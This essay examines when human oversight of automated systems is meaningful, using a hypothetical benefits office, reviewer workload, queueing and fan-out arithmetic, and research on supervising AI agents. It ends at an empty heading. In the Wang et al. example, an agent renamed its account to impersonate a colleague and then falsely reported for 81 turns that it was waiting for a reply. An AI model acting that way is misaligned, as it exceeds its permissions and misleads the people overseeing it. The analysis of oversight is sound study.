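# Meaningful human roles and judgement in fast automated systems

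## What people still do in automated systems, and when the role is meaningful

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an automated system and intervening to limit harm. Pilots do it while the autopilot flies, and radiologists do it when software marks up a scan. Software developers do it when they decide whether to allow a command from an AI agent, which is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The machine usually works faster than the people who watch it, and its owner often bought it because it does the task better than they do, so it is unclear what their oversight adds.

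In a hypothetical benefits office, software gathers a claimant's income records and household details, compares them with the rules, proposes an award or a refusal, and drafts the letter. A reviewer, meaning a person who checks a system's individual outputs before or after they take effect, sees the proposal on a screen and presses "approve". No money moves until she does, so formally she decides the claim. If she has forty seconds, sees the proposal without the payslips, and must explain every rejection in writing, what would have to change for her approval to be more than a signature?

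In brief, she would have to understand the matter, be able to change the outcome, and have the time and motive to do so. A role that gives its holder all of this is a meaningful one. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, draws the line in much the same place. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the system's decisions, as opposed to a formality or a symbolic gesture. It also borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally takes under the influence of a system's recommendation. If she accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. (The law applies tests of its own to the same question.)

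### From operating to supervising

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine runs a process by itself while a person oversees it, either adjusting it from time to time or giving it an instruction and waiting for the report. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning the automatic operation, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. He compares modelling this work to modelling "management" and doubts that any single model will fit.

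In the benefits office, different people carry out the six functions. Policy staff plan, a contractor programs, and the reviewer monitors and does some diagnosing and intervening when a claim looks odd. She learns from experience only if someone tells her which of her approvals were wrong.

People in automated systems are commonly described as in, on or out of the loop. When a claims reviewer is in the loop, the software pays a claim only after she approves it. When she is on the loop, the software pays claims automatically while she watches, and she can stop or reverse payments. When she is out of the loop, the software pays claims and nobody looks at individual cases. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost everyone described "in the loop" as the current default, and many expected a move to "on the loop" as confidence in the systems grows. One interviewee,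 speaking of the energy industry, foresaw a time to "incrementally release the human". A defence case differed because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the technology becomes.

Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), sort the three positions by causal role rather than by safety. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their taxonomy. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no output without her contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that she stands outside the normal causal chain and can prevent, modify or override what it produces. Oversight, on this account, is corrective. The benefits reviewer's click is constitutive by design, and it serves as oversight only if she would withhold it from a wrong claim, not if she approves everything as the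 last step in the software's process.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, she authorises consequential actions; in machine learning, her responses become training data. AI agents complicate human oversight because the user has all three roles and also wants her task finished.

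The loop shorthand doesn't specify which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the benefits office, the software does all of the gathering and analysing, proposes the decision, and acts once the reviewer clicks. She takes part only in the third stage and relies on what the software supplied in the first two. If it failed to fetch a landlord's letter, she can't discover the gap, however careful she is, unless she can open the file herself. Parasuraman and colleagues remark that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and in this office the reviewer reads the software's conclusion instead of the file that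 a caseworker used to read.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of what such a change does to the person is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates what he knows how to automate and leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", for which the designer may have provided little support.

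The tasks left to operators include taking over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge argues that the operator should then be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. He also lacks the running picture of the plant that manual operators carry in their heads. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

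Bainbridge thinks monitoring may be worse, though it looks easier, and concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The owner installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the rules are fully explicit, a computer applies them faster than the operator can follow, so he cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge at some higher level whether the results seem acceptable. And if the owner brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is hard to say by what standard the operator should judge them.

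People learn a process by running it and seeing whether their actions work. The first generation of monitors once ran the plant by hand, so they rely on skills that their successors will never acquire. Ironically, the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may also need the greatest investment in training. Operators notice that they are losing skills. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

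Her argument is mostly reasoning from a handful of studies of plant operators, and some parts of it apply to office work better than others. A benefits claim does not become unstable as a plant can, and a difficult one can usually wait until tomorrow, so any hurry comes from management, which could remove it. The irony of the leftover work, though, applies almost fully. If the software settles the plain cases and passes on those with contradictory income records or undocumented hardship, the reviewer gets only hard claims and no longer sees the plain ones from which she learned what a normal claim looks like. Mitchell and colleagues see early evidence that the same irony applies to people who oversee AI agents. A long-standing design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks" at every level of automation,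 on the ground that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively.

### Conditions on the person

Bainbridge explains how a role goes wrong but doesn't quite define a good one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) try to do so in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, where they treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and ask what a person needs to do that. They arrive at four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

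Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. She may need a stop button for a factory robot, while for software that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the organisation ignores by default. The EDPS describes a real case in which this power was missing. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied.

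Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. Self-control means that she can choose a course of action and follow it. Sleep deprivation can remove self-control, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means that she wants to do what the role is for. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is worthless because he lacks fitting intentions, even though he has power, knowledge and self-control.

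Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also, on a common philosophical view, the conditions of moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They grant that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, but defend the vagueness because different settings demand different amounts. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and calling someone effective means that she is effective enough for the job at hand. An employer would want to know how much is enough, but they leave that open.

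Applied to the benefits reviewer, the conditions turn a vague unease into checks that someone can carry out:

- Does her rejection stand, or does the system resubmit the claim to a colleague?
- Can she open the payslips and see why the software proposed a refusal?
- Could an ordinary person still pay attention at the end of the shift?
- Does her manager reward her for correct decisions or for cleared ones?

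Some features of the job undermine several conditions at once. Having only forty seconds per claim limits what she can know, and it also limits what she can do if she can't override the system after the time runs out. Requiring her to explain each rejection in writing has subtler effects. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but they warn that someone who must file a report after each override may let an output pass when she has no good explanation ready.

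### Conditions on the whole arrangement

A second account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), begins with weapons. It tries to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that diplomats and campaigners were already using without an agreed meaning. The paper draws on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own. It extends both conditions from a single person to a system of people and machines.

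The first idea becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The test is counterfactual, and for benefit claims it would run roughly as follows.

- If a claimant were entitled, then across a wide range of circumstances the system would award the benefit.
- If she were not entitled, it would not.
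- If the people whose reasons count changed their minds, for instance because parliament amended the rules, its behaviour would change accordingly.

A good record does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Claims software could go wrong in the same way if it had learned to recognise neatly completed forms. If most entitled people sent in neat forms, the software could look accurate overall while refusing an entitled person who struggles with paperwork.

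*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the action (send this draft, schedule this meeting), and distal reasons, which lie further behind it. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. For example, software that clears today's benefits queue exactly as instructed may still defeat the purpose of the benefit, which is to support people who qualify for it.

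The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The two groups together have the necessary understanding, but no one person does, so the condition is not met. The same could easily happen in the benefits office. The contractor's engineers might know that the software misreads irregular earnings but assume that the reviewer will notice, while the reviewer knows that her name is on the decision but assumes that the software reads payslips correctly.

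The two accounts differ on whether the reviewer is necessary. Sterz and colleagues assess the person overseeing the system, so if the office abolishes the reviewer's post and nobody else takes on the supervision, there is no oversight left to be effective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement. They allow that it may remain under meaningful control with nobody near the individual decision, provided that it tracks the reasons of, say, legislators and that someone further up the chain meets the tracing condition. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* shows how far this idea of control departs from the one in engineering, where control is mainly a causal relation between controller and machine. Meaningful human control depends more on how well the system's behaviour matches human reasons.

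Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also differ from Sterz and colleagues about bad intentions. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason. By the same logic, a ministry that deliberately tunes its software to refuse doubtful claims meaningfully controls that software. But a reviewer who willingly goes along with this would fail Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions.

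Tracking has its own difficulty. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the relevant reasons, once weighed, may not favour a single answer. Two conscientious caseworkers could disagree about a hardship payment without either being mistaken. It is then unclear what the software should track, and its output settles a question the reasons left open. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are more useful for judging whether a particular post is worth having, while tracking and tracing are better at exposing failures that no reviewer could fix from her desk.

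### What oversight should achieve

Both accounts describe what must be in place before oversight can work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition that also covers what oversight should achieve. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions require it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. It is deliberate in that an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure, often at several layers.

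Gaube and colleagues name three goals, in rising order of difficulty. In handover, the person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This requires the system to give up control and the person to have situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The EDPS would like welfare software to alert a human when income records conflict with declared income, and warns against assuming that systems will do this unprompted. In error detection, the person identifies faulty behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

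Three quantities make these goals easier to discuss. The error rate, *e*, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose that the software prepares 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong, so *e* is 5%. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 (*h* is 60%) and wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct ones (*f* is 2%). That leaves 20 of the software's errors and 19 new ones, a total of 39, which is 11 fewer than without her. If *f* were 4%, she would add 38 errors and the total would be 58, so the office would do better without her even though she still catches most of the software's mistakes. For synergy, the total must also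 be lower than she would achieve working alone, so the office needs to know her unaided error rate as well. This calculation assumes that her corrections are right and that all errors matter equally, but in a benefits office, wrongly refusing a family its rent money does more damage than overpaying it by a few pounds.

### What can erode, and why anyone should mind

A low catch rate means that something has failed, but it does not identify what. At least three things can decline, and one can decline without the others. Judgement is the ability to reach one's own view of a case and act on it. Understanding is knowledge of the subject, the system and the system's present state. Accountability means that someone can explain the decision and fairly be blamed for it. A reviewer may understand the software very well and still defer to it, as people do in experiments on deference. Another may judge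 every file soundly from what the screen shows, but not know that the software stopped importing one employer's payslips last month.

Accountability has several parts. Kozlovski imagines a panel that finds Herbert, an executive with the final say on hiring, responsible for a discriminatory rejection. The panel might mean that Herbert deserves sanction, that he is the one who can explain the choice, or that the choice reveals what he values. In a variant that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert rejects the applicant because an accredited system with a hidden bias recommended the rejection. He still made the decision, but he is in a poor position to explain it, and it reveals little about his values.

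People who lose meaningful choice may also become less knowledgeable. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are self-reports, so they do not establish that the participants knew less. Still, someone who believes she could not have changed the outcome has little reason to study the next case closely.

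How much any of this matters depends on why the organisation wants a person there. Some reasons concern results. People may catch the machine's mistakes, apply social norms, or handle unusual cases better. Whether these reasons hold depends on the evidence, and if *e* is low enough and *f* high enough, they favour removing the reviewer.

Other reasons concern dignity or legitimacy. The objections to autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list illustrate the difference. One is that robots cannot yet tell combatants from civilians, which better robots would resolve. Another is that a machine should never control a person's life or death, however advanced it is. A third is that nobody may be left to answer for a wrongful killing, which greater accuracy alone does not settle. Much less is at stake in a benefit claim, but a claimant may also think she is entitled to a decision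 from someone who can hear her out and answer for the result. Bainbridge adds that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. This reason falls between the two groups. It concerns public attitudes, so a reviewer who merely looks reassuring could satisfy it.

What the reviewer needs also depends on the purpose of the oversight. *Don't blame me* suggests that limited understanding and a limited causal contribution may be tolerable where oversight serves mainly to improve performance, but that both must be strong where it is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. Oversight meant to protect dignity requires at least as much. Dignity can justify keeping a reviewer who does not reduce errors, but a reviewer with forty seconds and no access to the file cannot give a claimant a hearing.

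## Speed and volume: how much one person can supervise

Suppose the benefits office receives 600 claims a day and a proper check takes four minutes, long enough to open the payslips and compare them with the software's summary. The office then needs 2,400 minutes of checking a day. After breaks, meetings and messages, a reviewer may have 400 minutes left for claims, so six reviewers would be just enough if nobody were ever ill. If the office plans for reviewers to be busy for 80% of that time, each will spend 320 minutes a day on checks, and the office will need 7.5 reviewers, or eight in practice.

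A single reviewer would have 40 seconds for each claim. She could instead spend her 400 minutes checking 100 claims properly and let the other 500 through unread. Assume again that the software gets 5% of claims wrong, which is about 30 a day, and that a proper check catches 60% of the errors. If she picks the 100 claims at random, they will contain about five errors and she will catch about three, or 10% of the day's total, even though she does every check well. Glancing at all 600 claims would be better only if a glance catches more than 10% of errors, and the office would have to test her to find out.

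The amount of checking needed also depends heavily on the software. Suppose that the office tolerates wrong decisions in a share *t* of claims. If reviewers pick claims at random and never overturn a correct one, the share they must check is

(1 − *t*/*e*)/*h*,

where *e* is the software's error rate and *h* is the catch rate on the claims they check. Let *t* be 2% and *h* be 80%. Software with an error rate of 2.5% then needs checks on 25% of claims, or 150 a day. At an error rate of 3% it needs checks on 42%, or 250 a day. The two systems differ by three wrong claims in 600, which hardly anyone would notice in ordinary use, yet one needs two-thirds more review than the other. Above an error rate of 10%, the office would miss its target even if reviewers checked everything.

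### Why busy reviewers create queues

An office manager may wonder why she should pay eight people to do the work of six. The reason is that claims arrive unevenly and some take much longer than four minutes, so a reviewer who is busy nearly all the time builds up a queue. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer handles claims that arrive at random and take widely varying times. The average time from a claim's arrival to the decision is

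*W* = *s*/(1 − ρ),

where *s* is the average time per check and ρ (rho) is the share of her time that is occupied.

The formula follows from Little's law, a general result about queues. A new claim waits for the claims ahead of it and then for its own check, so if there are *L* claims ahead on average, *W* = *s* + *Ls*. By Little's law, *L* equals the arrival rate multiplied by *W*. The arrival rate multiplied by *s* is ρ, so *W* = *s* + ρ*W*, which rearranges to the formula.

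When checks average four minutes, a claim takes 20 minutes, including waiting, at 80% utilisation, 40 minutes at 90% and 80 minutes at 95%. The model somewhat overstates delays in a well-run office. If every check took exactly four minutes, the times at 80% and 95% would be 12 and 42 minutes. Sharing a queue reduces delays even more. If eight reviewers were each busy 75% of the time, a claim would take 16 minutes with separate queues, but less than five if they shared one. Under any arrangement, the queue grows without limit if utilisation reaches 100%.

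A benefit claim can usually wait 80 minutes without harm. The greater danger to oversight is that the reviewer shortens her checks, because few other things she could do would clear the backlog as well. If she is busy 95% of the time and starts spending two minutes on each claim instead of four, her utilisation halves and the average time for a claim, including waiting and review, falls from 80 minutes to under four. Her manager sees faster decisions, but nobody sees whether she is catching fewer errors unless someone tests her separately.

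### How many machines one person can run

The claims reviewer handles finished proposals one at a time. People who supervise robots or AI agents divide their attention among machines that keep working in the meantime. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of machines that one person can run the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. Then

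fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a developer runs coding agents that each work for 20 minutes and then need five minutes of her attention. She can run five, because she can attend to the other four while one works. But five agents take up all 25 minutes of each cycle, so she is at 100% utilisation, and any question that takes extra time makes the other agents wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) therefore add waiting time to interaction time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of operators controlling several drones. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to reorient herself, or has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise that the machine needs attention. If the developer's agents wait five minutes on average, the fan-out is 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3. In their simulation, including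 the waits lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because of loss of situation awareness.

More capable agents can work longer alone, but they also leave more to check, so they may not solve the problem. If an agent runs for an hour and needs five minutes of attention, the developer can manage a fan-out of 13. If properly checking that hour of work takes 20 minutes, the fan-out falls to four, which is fewer agents than she could run before. A large fan-out may therefore reflect only how quickly she can give each agent its next instruction, leaving out the time she needs to find out what it has done.

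### The time left to intervene

In the fan-out model, a neglected machine gradually becomes less useful, but some machines do damage while they are neglected. The supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. The time available for these four steps is the intervention window.

According to the order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued against the American stockbroker Knight Capital in 2013, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, incoming orders activated an obsolete function on that server. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and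 staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server began to trade. Over about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades. The firm lost over $460 million on the resulting positions, or about $10 million a minute. Staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. One of the firm's main tools for watching its positions raised no automatic alerts, so staff had to spot any problem themselves.

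The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are meant to shorten some of these steps. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must follow within five seconds of the relevant event. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about $850,000, so most of the loss would still have been avoidable after a prompt alert. The alert helps the trader notice a problem sooner and the kill function helps her act sooner, but in between she still has to work out whether she is looking at a fault or a busy market. Cancelling open orders also does nothing about trades that have already gone through.

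Another rule in the same regulation requires firms to have a throttle that automatically disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions. The strategy stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. She does not have to make the urgent decision to stop it, and she can wait to restart it until she understands what happened.

AI agents mostly act more slowly than trading software, but their mistakes can be harder to recognise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between mistake and visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.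 A person reading the log during the run would therefore often have had a long time to intervene.

These figures have three limitations. Wang and colleagues date the visible failure to the final output or the end of the run, so it comes late partly by definition. An AI model, Claude, did the annotation. They also studied only failed runs, so the figures don't show how often an attentive reader would have raised a false alarm.

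A check at the end may come too late. Wang and colleagues give an example from an earlier test, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back, and if the action had been a payment, the money would have been gone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when agents interact.

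### Attention as the bottleneck at Anthropic

The most detailed public figures on how people divide their attention among AI agents come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and builds such agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars and hiring records with 17 interviews. By August 2026, agents that employees had started and were steering worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

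That ratio depends on how one counts. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), agent hours include the time models spend computing and using tools, added up across all the helper agents a session may launch, but exclude waits of more than half an hour. Human hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. If people actually worked 50 hours, the ratio would be 4.8 to one. But the August figure leaves out agents that run without anyone steering them. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 explains in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that agent hours had already overtaken human hours in March if one counts both steered and unsteered agents.

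Wilmers and colleagues also estimate how long employees would need to read everything that their agents write. They assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, the unit in which language models produce text. Even for non-technical employees, the reading would fill half the work week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly figures for several departments:

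| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

As Hochstein remarks, a week has only 168 hours. Each engineer or researcher would need more than ten colleagues who did nothing but read. Nobody has to read all the agents' output, because some is intermediate work and automated tests can check much of the code. But 250 words a minute is a comfortable pace for ordinary prose, and anyone deciding whether a contract or a program is correct will read more slowly. The estimate fits the earlier point about fan-out, since these engineers can keep their agents busy but can't know most of what the agents have written.

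According to Park, the agent spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. In the Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also gives the figure as a share of elapsed time, but the subheading misstates it as a share of delays. Even the correct figure doesn't prove that employees were overstretched, since an agent also waits while its user takes a break. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters much to the business.

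A waiting agent can't do any damage until someone answers, so the intervention window stays open, as it never did at Knight. But waiting also looks like waste, and a company that wants more output has an obvious reason to encourage quicker answers or let agents proceed without asking.

Employees must also work out which agent to answer first. One engineer compared the agents to children who are as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. If a request doesn't indicate how urgent it is, the engineer has to examine it to find out whether it can wait.

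Employees have responded with what Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, calls meta-work, which is work on managing agents rather than on the task itself. They write instructions for agents, build dashboards to monitor them, and have one agent review another's output or sort its requests. Fortin reports that meta-work grew from 10% of the average employee's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Over twelve months, the number of written instructions that agents must always follow grew from a few hundred to 8,500.

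The 22% is a share of sessions, estimated by an automated classifier from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) presents it as a share of employees' time, which the method can't measure. The growth still indicates that some of the attention agents free up goes into supervising them. Much of that supervision concerns the arrangements agents work under rather than any particular output.

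Engineers submit about five times as many code changes as they did in December 2025, and so far the extra volume has not visibly harmed quality. Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed it. But this measure includes only faults that somebody noticed, and if people read less of what agents write, they may find fewer mistakes.

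These figures may not apply to other companies. Anthropic sells the product whose effects it measured, it tripled in size within a year, and it did not publish the raw data. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the study, which also covers a fall in junior hiring and appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on a wider base of interviews at 58 companies, though all are Anthropic customers. It finds that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish measures of how well people oversee their agents' actions. Comparable figures from competitors would help show which of these patterns are specific to Anthropic.

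### When asking less often is safer

If attention is limited, someone has to decide which actions a person reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats this as a question of how to allocate a limited budget of attention. The paper considers a coding agent with a guard, software that scores each proposed action for risk and either lets it run or sends it to a reviewer. Turan collected 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify, and labelled each as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. The penalty for letting a forbidden action run was 50 times the penalty for asking about a safe one. With penalties like these and a reviewer who never errs, the total penalty is lowest when the guard sends her almost everything.

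Turan then simulates a reviewer who tires. She is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, after which her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, she has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the fiftieth review and a 20% chance from the sixty-fifth onwards. A cautious guard now does harm, because each needless question makes her less likely to catch a dangerous action later.

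| Reviews before reliability falls | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline. If a reviewer tired only slightly, seeing everything would still work best. The percentages that get through are high partly because the guard performs poorly on such difficult cases, so they are not estimates for a real office. The model does show that adding reviews can make a system less safe, even if a competent person does her best on every one. Experiments would have to measure how steeply real reviewers' performance declines.

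The number of requests also depends on how cautious the guard is. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of several reviewers. It judged 87 safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious role. If those labels decided which actions needed a person, the pragmatic role would send the human reviewer 38 requests and the cautious role 80. Whoever chooses the role therefore also chooses the human reviewer's workload, and Turan thinks people usually make this choice by intuition.

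## Overload, monotony and fatigue

Turan had to assume how fast a reviewer tires. Psychologists have tried to measure this since the 1940s, and their results are messier. Attention suffers when a person has too much or too little to do. Even someone who is neither busy nor bored can stop noticing a warning she has seen many times. The benefits reviewer could face all three problems in one day, with a backlog in the morning, a run of flawless claims after lunch, and the same pop-up about missing postcodes throughout.

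### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. The same claim can be light work for an experienced reviewer and heavy work for a trainee, so counting claims doesn't measure workload. Researchers most often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which a person rates a task on six scales from 0 to 100. The version below comes from *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of infusion pumps with critical care nurses.

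| Scale | What the person rates |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding the task was |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding it was |
| Temporal demand | How hurried the pace was |
| Performance | How well she succeeded (0 is good, 100 is poor) |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed she felt |

In the original version, she also judges how much each scale mattered for the task, and the score is a weighted average. Most researchers now take the plain average, known as the raw score. If the reviewer rates her morning 70, 5, 85, 40, 65 and 55, in the order of the table, her raw score is 53. For desk work, researchers may drop physical demand, as *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* did for patient monitoring. Without that scale, her score would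 be 63.

A score of 53 is hard to interpret by itself. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews experiments with a set of simulated cockpit tasks. The average score was 25 for easy versions and 63 for hard ones, but some easy versions scored as high as 56 and some hard ones as low as 45. It makes more sense to compare the reviewer's own scores under different conditions. Her answers also depend on what she notices, so if she missed ten errors without realising it, she could honestly rate her performance as good.

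A secondary task measures spare capacity instead. The reviewer might press a button whenever a light flashes, and slower presses would suggest that the claims are taking up more of her attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched a dial for irregular movements and also responded to occasional flashes. As time passed, they detected fewer movements and pressed the button more slowly. Both changes were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. However, the extra task adds to the load it is supposed to measure, people may neglect either task in favour of the other, and few managers would want to use the method in a benefits office.

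Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity also change with mental effort. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) reports that combinations of these signals can identify a person's load with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but only with body-worn sensors and eye trackers that many workplaces could not use. The signals also respond to coffee, bright light and arguments with colleagues.

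### When there is too much to attend to

Working memory holds only about four items. Conklin and colleagues argue that thinking breaks down beyond this limit rather than just slowing. Moderate pressure can help people perform, but severe stress narrows their attention to whatever seems central. A reviewer with a backlog of claims might compare the proposed award with the declared income and never look at the household details, where the mistake is. Her manager would see nothing unusual, because she still opens the claim and presses the button.

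She may also drop some tasks. Checking is easy to drop because a skipped check usually has no visible result, while an unanswered telephone keeps ringing. She may also rely on shortcuts for the checks she still makes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and probably work in most cases. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault, which is when a careful human check would have been most useful.

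### When too little happens

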